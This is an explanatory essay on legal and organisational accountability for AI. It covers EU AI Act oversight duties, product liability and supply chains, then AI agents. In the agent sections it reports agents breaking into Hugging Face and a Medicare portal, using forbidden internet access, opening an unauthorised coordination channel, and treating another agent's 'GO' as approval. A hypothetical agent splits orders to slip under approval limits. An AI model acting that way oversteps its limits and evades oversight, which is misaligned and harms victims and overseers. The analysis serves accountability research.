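| Oversight | Design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively | Choose people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Instructions | Write them | Follow them |
| Data | Check the data used for training and testing | Check that any data it controls and puts into the tool are relevant and representative |
| Problems in use | Investigate and correct them | Monitor the tool, and if it presents a risk, stop using it and report this |
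| Logs | Make the tool record events automatically | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Applicants | Give the employer the information it needs | Tell applicants that it is using the tool |

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a design that lets a reviewer understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely. The design must also help her remain aware of automation bias, though awareness is unlikely to be enough for a reviewer who has 29 seconds per file.

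Article 14 specifies how many reviewers are needed only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of names. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities, probably the most important users of these systems, if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

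The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the employer's duties. It doesn't specify how long a review should take, though "necessary support" could reasonably include time. It also leaves employers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures the provider has specified, so the vendor's instructions matter a great deal. If they specify five minutes for each rejected applicant, 800 applicants need about 67 hours, and an employer that allows eight hours is clearly not following them. If they specify only that a qualified person should check the results, a breach is much harder to prove. A vendor that advertises how much time its tool saves has little reason to write the stricter instructions.

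These articles cover two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight fairly well: the power to change a result and the knowledge to see that something is wrong. They do less about a reviewer's intentions, since they don't expressly stop an employer from requiring reports only when reviewers override a result.

Neither article gives the recruiter any duties of her own. She has to check the results because her employer told her to, and a regulator would act against the employer for giving her too little training or authority. That offers her some protection from becoming a moral crumple zone, though her employer could still discipline her for a mistake.

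### The postponed dates

These rules were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 and to systems built into products, such as medical devices, a year later. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. According to its recitals, the reasons were the late preparation of the technical standards that providers were supposed to use and delays in setting up national authorities.

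According to the law firm Cooley, providers that lawfully put a type of system on the market before the deadline can keep selling it without taking on the new duties, as long as they do not materially change its design. The vendor could therefore launch its screening tool in November 2027 and stay outside the rules for years. A major redesign would bring the tool under the rules, even if it was meant to make the tool fairer. This gives vendors a reason to leave an old model unchanged, although the exemption may matter less than it seems because they update AI products often.

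Until then, employers have only a general duty to support their staff's understanding of AI. The same regulation weakened this duty, and Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, notes that the duty no longer requires any particular result. The stricter training requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems remains, but will apply only from the later dates.

### When a deployer becomes the provider

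A company can take on the provider's duties without building anything. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, although a contract can allocate the duties differently
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

Under the Act, substantial modifications include changes that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affect whether the system meets the requirements. Moving the cut-off from 60 to 50 would probably not qualify, since the vendor expects customers to choose their cut-offs. Retraining the tool on the employer's promotion records might.

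The third route could surprise more employers. Suppose the employer cancels its contract with the vendor and sets up a general-purpose chatbot to score CVs instead. That changes the chatbot's purpose to hiring, so the employer may become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to produce technical documentation, test the system's accuracy and design the oversight for a model it didn't train and can't inspect.

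When a company takes over in this way, the original provider stops being the provider of that system but has to help the new one. The 2026 amendments specify that, where relevant, it must hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. It does not have to help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can therefore avoid this duty with a sentence in its terms of use. An employer that ignores the sentence would have all the provider's duties without a right to the information it needs to fulfil them.

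The exemption makes sense because a company that sells a general assistant can't prepare documentation for every use it has ruled out. The exemption is harder to defend if the company knows that thousands of customers use its product to screen applicants anyway.

### Suing over defective software

A breach of the AI Act can lead to a fine, but the Act does not itself give an injured person a right to compensation. The new Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985, gives that right. Liability is strict, so a claimant has to prove only that a defect in the product caused them damage. The directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, but doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

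Suppose a Spanish clinic uses an American company's software to read scans, and the software contains an image model from another company. It misses a tumour, and the delay harms a patient. She can look for someone to sue in this order:

1. She can sue the American manufacturer. If the image model was defective and made the software defective, she can sue its maker too.
2. Because the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also sue the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.
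3. If there is neither an importer nor a representative, she can sue a fulfilment service provider, a company that stores, packs or ships products for others. This will seldom help with software that customers download.
4. If she can't identify any of these companies in the EU, she can ask the distributor to name one, or its own supplier. If it doesn't do so within a month, she can sue the distributor. Some online marketplaces are in the same position.

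The clinic is not on the list because it only used the software. If it had substantially modified the software outside the manufacturer's control and then put it into service, it would count as a manufacturer. It could still defend itself by proving that the defect was in a part it hadn't changed. The original manufacturer remains liable for defects that existed before the change, whereas under the AI Act the original provider stops being the provider. After a modification, the company a regulator holds responsible may therefore differ from the one a patient can sue.

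A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release, so learning is not in itself an excuse. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when they released the product. They lose that defence if the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates that were under their control. They may still argue that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although countries can restrict this defence. The unforeseeable behaviour that worried Matthias would probably lead to disputes over this second defence.

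The patient also gets help with proof. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose that evidence
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during reasonably foreseeable use.

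If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its connection to the harm, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Hilbert's proposal is similar, but it would apply whenever the harm was of a foreseeable kind.

A claimant generally has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. But the AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for only six months unless the system's purpose calls for longer, so evidence may disappear before she asks for it. Until the Act's high-risk rules apply, claimants also have fewer safety rules whose breach would lead a court to presume that a product is defective.

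Companies liable for the same damage are jointly liable, so the patient can claim the whole amount from the manufacturer of the scan-reading software even if the maker of the image model is bankrupt. A third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability either. In the Florida case, Tesla owed only a third of the compensatory damages. If a European court found the same losses and a defect that helped to cause them, Tesla would owe the full $129 million. It could then try to recover part of that from the driver. The directive does not provide for punitive damages.

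The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. If a country is late, a victim there can't rely on the directive against a private company. The courts would still have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the victim might be able to claim against the state for losses caused by the delay.

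### The law that never came

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, to cover claims based on fault. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

Suppose the scan-reading software works well, but the clinic ignores the instructions and uses it on the wrong type of scan. The patient can't blame a defect, so she has to show that the clinic was careless and that its carelessness produced the wrong result. The withdrawn directive would have let a court order disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system and, once she had proved that the clinic disregarded the instructions, presume that this caused the wrong result. How much help she gets with proof now depends on the country where she sues.

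| Harm | EU rules on compensation | Left mainly to national law |
|---|---|---|
| Defective software injures a patient | Product Liability Directive | The amount, and how the companies share it |
| A clinic uses good software carelessly | No general rule | Fault, proof and the amount |
| An employer breaks Article 22 when it rejects an applicant | A right to compensation under the GDPR | Court procedure and the amount |
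| A tool unlawfully disadvantages women | Equality directives, which shift the burden of proof once the facts suggest discrimination | Penalties and the amount |
| A chatbot's bad advice costs a company money | No general rule | The whole claim, under contract or negligence law |

The woman who scored 57 would get little from the Product Liability Directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes, but not a missed interview. She would have to show that the employer or the vendor broke data protection or equality law, or find a claim in national law.

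### Chains that nobody can see to the end

All these rules assume that somebody in the chain has the necessary information or can get it. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) give reasons to doubt this in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains*. They describe AI services as the joint work of many companies linked by flows of data. Each company can see only the part of the chain that falls within what they call its "accountability horizon".

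Suppose the screening vendor uses a language model to extract facts from CVs. A large AI company trained the model, and a smaller one adapted it for office documents. The adaptation made the model worse at reading foreign job titles, which is why the applicant scored 57 instead of 63. The employer sees only the score. The vendor sees the extracted facts but doesn't know why one is missing. The smaller company knows what it changed but has never tested the model on CVs, and the large company may not know that the adapted version exists.

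The AI Act deals with this chain mostly through contracts. Under Article 25, the vendor and the companies that supply its components must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the vendor needs. The vendor could discover the problem this way if it asks the right question. But a small vendor has little power to negotiate with a large AI company, and the model contract terms that the Commission's AI Office may publish are voluntary. Suppliers of free and open-source components, other than general-purpose models, don't have to make such an agreement.

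Responsibility for the smaller company's change is also uncertain. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts a general-purpose model counts as the provider of a new one only if the change is large, which as a rough guide means using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most adaptations use far less. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must ensure that a smaller change complies. The official documentation might then describe a model that the vendor isn't using.

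The solution in SCHUFA doesn't solve this problem either. Treating the credit agency's score as the decision helped OQ because the agency knew how it had calculated the score. If the rejected applicant takes her question one step up the chain, the vendor there can't fully answer it.

Joint liability works better for this kind of chain. An injured patient can sue the manufacturer of the finished product without knowing which supplier caused the defect. The manufacturer then has a strong reason to find out, and to choose suppliers that will help it trace defects. But this rule mainly covers injuries and damaged property, so an applicant or borrower rejected because of a faulty score can't use it.

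## Who answers when AI agents carry out most of the steps?

People at the vendor of a screening tool choose in advance the steps it takes for every applicant, but an AI agent chooses most of its own steps. Someone gives the agent a goal and access to some tools, and it repeatedly picks a step, carries it out and checks the result, sometimes for days.

Suppose the owner of a clothing shop asks an agent to restock for winter. She gives it her sales records, her email account and a budget of £5,000, and tells it to ask her before placing any order above £1,000. The agent writes to eleven suppliers, compares their offers and places five orders of £950. The shop now has 190 new coats, although it sold 60 last winter. The owner approved none of the orders because each was below her limit.

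Hilbert is right that an unbroken chain leads back to a person, but nobody decided to order 190 coats. The owner set a vague goal and a limit that applied to each order separately. If she had checked the orders that evening, she might still have been able to cancel them. She could have relied on a human buyer to mention that 190 coats seemed a lot. With an agent, she has to use more of her judgement during set-up, and the rest in a few approvals and a review afterwards.

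Approvals are the easiest of these to get wrong. If she had asked to approve every order above £50, she might have received dozens of requests and stopped reading them by the thirtieth. A permission works without her attention. A limit of £1,000 a day on the shop's bank card would have blocked the second order even if she was asleep, but she would have had to anticipate the problem.

### The human decisions behind the Hugging Face incident

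In a July 2026 security test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is a much larger case of the same kind. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". That is true of the intrusion, but people made many decisions before and after it. The table combines OpenAI's accounts with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

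| When | Who | What they decided or left undone |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tests | OpenAI | Set 898 tasks to measure how well its models could attack software. Its models had never solved 198 of them |
| Before the tests | OpenAI | Left off safeguards that its customers' versions have |
| Before the tests | OpenAI | Kept the agents off the internet but let them install software through an internal service |
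| Before the tests | OpenAI | Did not extend its monitoring of models' written reasoning to these tests |
| Late May | An internal team | Saw an agent exchanging messages with others and cases of forbidden internet access, but the warning did not lead to an adequate response |
| 27 June | On-call staff | Traced a security alert to one of the tests and advised that it did not have to stop |
| 5 to 7 July | Incident responders and others at OpenAI | Shut down and repaired the internal service, then resumed the tests |
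| 16 July | Hugging Face | Announced the intrusion, which it had also reported to the police, without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 20 and 21 July | OpenAI | Told Hugging Face, and the next day the public |

OpenAI wrote in its first statement on the incident (OpenAI, 2026) that it had intentionally left the safeguards off to measure what the models could do. That does not explain the lack of monitoring, since a monitor that only alerts staff need not change a model's score. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate may be generous, because the company has since used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors.

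The choice of tasks also mattered. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. Some may have had no solution, and the agents rarely gave up. OpenAI is now training its models to report that a task is impossible or to stop.

Restarting the tests on 7 July is an even stronger reason to hold OpenAI responsible than switching off the safeguards. By then, people at the company had seen agents communicate without permission, reach the internet and take control of an internal service, so another escape was foreseeable even if the target was not. But this knowledge was spread across different people, and the leaders who handled the July outage did not realise how significant the agents' messages were. OpenAI as an organisation may have known enough to keep the tests stopped, even if no single person did.

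The on-call staff are the most likely to become a moral crumple zone. OpenAI's technical report records their advice of 27 June but does not name anyone who designed the tests or approved the restart. The company's remedies suggest that its rules were part of the problem. It is writing clearer rules on who must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, a dangerous run would continue if an employee was too busy or unsure to act.

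Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how the events are described. Its first statement said that its own security team had discovered the activity, but the alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour separately, but it was not their job to decide which managers were at fault.

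Telling the victim is also a human decision. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". How much blame OpenAI deserves for the delay depends on whether its staff knew in June and chose not to tell the government for about three months, or did not find out until September because their monitoring failed.

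### When agents work together

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports METR's finding that more than 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board in the Hugging Face incident, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 carried out the attack. OpenAI had meant most of the agents to work separately. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the agents' actions within hours, but it did not learn whose agents they were until OpenAI got in touch.

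An agent can also accept another agent's approval when neither has the authority to give it. In one exchange, an agent paused because its written reasoning described the next action as unauthorised. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued. A log might record this as an approval, although no person had given one. Other agents running the same software under the same instructions declined to take part.

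Ordinary business could produce similar confusion. Suppose one of the coat suppliers also uses an agent. The shop's agent asks how to get the lowest price, and the supplier's agent suggests a larger order. The shop's owner might say that the supplier's agent persuaded her agent to buy more, and the supplier might say that the shop's agent had asked. Each company has a log of only its own agent's reasoning.

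A team of agents inside one company can fail less noticeably, when each does its own part and none checks the whole. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a project manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents were told to write software that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

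In the test group of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient, but the $1,000 limit left enough money to treat only 14 people. The agents therefore had to choose between missing patients and exceeding the budget.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, software written by a team of agents had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than software written by a single agent, missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the two weakest. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent or by testing a team on a different task.

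Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in a group may fail to help in an emergency. Agents in teams ran the finished software on real data less often than single agents did, so they noticed fewer of its failures. When they noticed one, they were less likely to fix it and more likely to treat it as another agent's job. Once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the software, found the harm and tried to fix it, the average difference between single agents and teams shrank from 24 points to 4.

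They then tried several ways to close the gap:

| Change to the team | Average gain in sepsis patients caught, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) |
| A written safety specification from the manager | 15.2 |
| One agent named as safety lead | 26.4 |
| Both a safety lead and a specification | 31.8 |

The safety lead was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any part of it. Telling all eight programmers that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, nor did having them review one another's work. Appointing a safety lead resembles Thompson's advice to name particular people to watch how an organisation works. But the safety lead is still software, so a person has to answer for whether the team had one and whether anyone tested that it did its job.

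The evidence is strongest for the sepsis task. In the news task, agents in teams also neglected failures outside their own part, but this neglect explained the gap much less clearly. All the models were Anthropic's, and an AI system judged from the agents' transcripts whether they had tested, noticed or ignored a problem. The programmers in the sepsis team kept too strictly to their assigned tasks, but agents can also go far beyond them, as those that broke into Hugging Face did. An instruction to fix any problem, wherever it is, could make this more likely unless the agent's access is firmly limited.

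### Finding the agent and step that went wrong

Researchers have begun to automate "failure attribution", which means tracing a failure to its source. The usual aim is to find the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have turned failure into success. This is the but-for test with an added rule that the earliest mistake is chosen when several pass the test. In the accidents Elish describes, by contrast, blame fell on the people who acted last.

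An agent's original mistake is often hard to distinguish from later copies of it. In an example from *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidential birthplaces farthest apart. One agent misreads the result as Quincy and Honolulu, and the others carry the error into the final answer. The paper's method examines important handovers between agents and checks whether the receiving agent introduced a mistake, passed one on or repaired it. An older approach traces only which steps depended on which, and in the paper's tests that information alone gave mixed results.

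Recent methods achieve the following:

| Records of failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues: 1,228 records from five test sets | 66.8% | 57.6% |
| Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*: 184 records, averaging 22 steps | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Luo and colleagues: 1,140 records, averaging 156 steps | about 52% | 22–24% |

The rows are not directly comparable. For the 184 shorter records, for example, Luo and colleagues gave the AI model the correct answer to the original task, but Guo and colleagues did not. The drop on long records matters most for real incidents, because Hugging Face's log was more than a hundred times as long as the average record in the last row.

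Mistakes that researchers plant may also be easier to find than natural ones. Guo and colleagues' method found the right step in 68% of cases on average in the three test sets with planted mistakes, but in only 43% in the two with natural ones. The advantage of planting mistakes is that researchers know the right answer. For *Who&When Pro* (2026), researchers created 12,326 examples by replaying successful runs up to a certain point and then inserting a failure.

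With natural failures, there may be no single right answer about which step was the cause. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts read the same records and marked the steps they thought had caused the failure. They disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one analyst may think an agent should have searched the web first, while another would accept starting with code. An automated method that is marked wrong on such a test may therefore have given an answer that a competent engineer would defend.

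In and colleagues conclude that language models are better at this work than earlier tests suggested. When they ran a model several times on the same record, its answers covered many of the experts' different views. That would help an engineer looking for things to fix, but it would help a court less because the judge would still have to choose between the explanations.

Finding the agent that made the mistake also doesn't settle who should pay. If one company runs the whole team, the mistake traces to that company whichever agent made it. If the agents belong to different companies, as in the coats example, identifying the agent could decide the case. A method that names the right agent in 52% of long records does much better than guessing among several agents, but its result would be weak evidence on its own.

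### Keeping the evidence from the start

Hu, Huang and colleagues argue in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (May 2026) that companies should design agents so that nobody has to reconstruct the chain from ordinary logs. Their proposal extends the idea of decision provenance. The records should let people measure each party's contribution, trace it to evidence, and intervene before the harm is done.

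They measure a party's contribution by comparing two probabilities:

contribution = P(harm, given what happened) − P(harm, if the party's decisions are removed)

Suppose agents with the shop's settings order far too much in 40% of cases. A daily spending limit would reduce this to 10%, so the owner's contribution is 30 percentage points. A better model would reduce it to 25%, so the developer's contribution is 15 points. Removing the supplier's bulk discount would reduce it to 20%, so the supplier's contribution is 20 points.

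Under the proposal, each party's share also depends on what it could reasonably have foreseen. The standard is objective, so a company can't escape responsibility by avoiding tests that might reveal problems. If the supplier had no way of knowing how many coats the shop usually sold, its share is zero, and the owner and the developer divide responsibility 30 to 15, or two to one. Any responsibility left over goes to institutions, such as regulators, that could have closed the gap but did not.

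The formula does not determine how much responsibility is left for institutions. The owner could bear two-thirds and the developer one-third, leaving institutions with nothing, or they could bear 30% and 15%, leaving institutions with 55%. Both splits satisfy the rules, so someone would have to choose between them on other grounds. Hu and colleagues accept that nobody can observe the two probabilities directly, and that investigators would have to estimate them by replaying or altering recorded runs.

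They would allow a company to deploy a system of agents only if it met five conditions:

1. The documentation shows how the parts of the system affect one another.
2. Testing covers every combination of parts that could be active together.
3. Each organisation has set out its obligations and the limits within which it can intervene, and the parties have agreed how much weight to give each kind of responsibility.
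4. People have practised the plan for responding to an incident.
5. The company has checked with users that its way of obtaining informed consent works.

The fourth condition takes little effort to meet and might have helped at OpenAI, where a practice run could have exposed the confusion over who had to respond to warnings. The second is much harder to meet. An agent with 20 optional tools that can all run together has more than a million possible combinations, so a company would have to restrict which tools can be active at once or test only a sample. The first can miss connections that agents create themselves. A diagram of OpenAI's tests would have shown most of the agents as separate, as planned, and omitted the channel they made.

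Hu and colleagues tested one part of the idea by training monitors to read the first part of an agent's record and predict whether the run would fail. The monitors did much better than chance on four sets of tasks. In web tasks, one warning sign was an unsuitable search query, which typically appeared a quarter of the way through the run and carried about a 51% risk of failure. If that figure is accurate and every such run were stopped, nearly half of the stopped runs would otherwise have succeeded. The monitors also predicted task failure, which is not always harmful. The researchers assign part of the responsibility for the bad query to the search tool's developer, but they base this on their own judgement, not on the monitor's calculation.

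One objection is that so much record-keeping would favour large companies and slow useful products. Hu and colleagues reply that lack of trust is already holding back agent use, and that good records would increase trust. That may be true for the industry as a whole, but a three-person company would still have to pay for the records before it earned anything from increased trust.

### Who should pay?

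Some proposals concern how much a victim must prove. Under negligence, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI had not taken reasonable care. It could point to the missing monitoring and the June warning. OpenAI could reply that its agents had exploited flaws nobody knew about. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would only have to show that OpenAI's agents had caused the damage.

The best argument for a negligence standard is that it gives companies a reason to be careful. A company that monitors its agents and stops them at the first warning owes nothing if they still cause harm. Strict liability could also discourage companies from testing what a model can do before they release it.

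Strict liability, however, makes a company consider whether to take a risk at all. Suppose even a carefully run test has a 1% chance of causing $5 million of damage to outsiders, an expected cost to them of $50,000. Under negligence, a careful company pays none of that and may run a hundred such tests without asking whether each is worth it. The argument for strict liability is strongest for victims like Hugging Face, which had no say in the test and no share in its benefits, and weaker for the shop owner, who chose the agent's permissions herself.

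Other proposals concern which company should pay. The argument for making the deployer pay is that it chooses the agent's goal and permissions and gains from delegating the work. The coat suppliers dealt with the shop and may not know which model its agent uses. If a human buyer had placed the orders, the shop would normally have to honour them, and it would be odd if replacing him with software removed that obligation. But the shop could sue a human buyer for going beyond his instructions, which it can't do with software.

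The argument for holding the developer responsible is that it can often prevent the harm more cheaply. Suppose 10,000 shops use an agent that tends to split large orders to stay under approval limits. The developer could fix this for £500,000, while checking for it would cost each shop £200 a year, or £2 million a year in total. But the owner is better placed to set the spending limit, because it takes her a minute and the developer doesn't know how many coats she needs. Who should be responsible therefore depends on the type of failure, which a court would need records to identify.

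In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer, so an outsider wouldn't have to choose which to hold responsible. But most businesses use a model that another company made. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2 December 2026), Rossini still finds gaps in liability for agents, "especially for AI model developers".

Mandatory traceability is compatible with any of these rules, and its supporters can argue that none of them works well without it. Hugging Face had records of thousands of actions but could not name the company behind them. Requiring agents to identify themselves would help with those that comply. For agents that have escaped their limits, the company running them would also need to record and check their outgoing connections.

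### What has become law

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in the US Senate on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI announced its agents' part in the attack. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that he cited the incident, but the bill is mainly about agents that consumers use. Senator Warner's office (2026) describes it as setting rights and responsibilities for these agents. *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026), also from his office, presented an earlier draft that aimed to open up the market for them.

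*Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* describes a draft that would have required online platforms with more than 50 million monthly US users to let people authorise an agent to manage their accounts and transactions. The draft also set requirements for the agents. The law professor Ellen Goodman (2026) sees a benefit in this, because independent agents could help people find better deals and avoid manipulative designs, whereas platforms could use their own agents to control what people do. This benefit concerns whose interests an agent serves, and would do little for a company that another company's test agents had attacked.

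Two other bills address the problem more directly. The version of the AI LEAD Act on congress.wiki has separate sections on developers' and deployers' liability, a federal right to sue, and a part on "unconscionable" limits on liability. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced on 23 July, would require large developers to be able to slow down or shut off their most powerful models on a government order. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that companies would have to notify the government only of certain serious events, and only if these happened outside "structured testing". OpenAI could argue that its agents were in a structured test the whole time, even while inside another company's servers.

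| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Negligence | Already part of ordinary law, including for harm involving agents |
| Strict liability | EU law for defective software in products marketed after 9 December 2026, but only for certain kinds of damage |
| No defence that the AI acted autonomously | Law in California since January 2026 (AB 316) |
| Mandatory logs | In the EU's AI Act for high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest |
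| The five conditions for deploying agents | A research proposal |
| AI AGENT Act, AI LEAD Act and AI Kill Switch Act | Bills in the US Congress, none of which appears to have become law |
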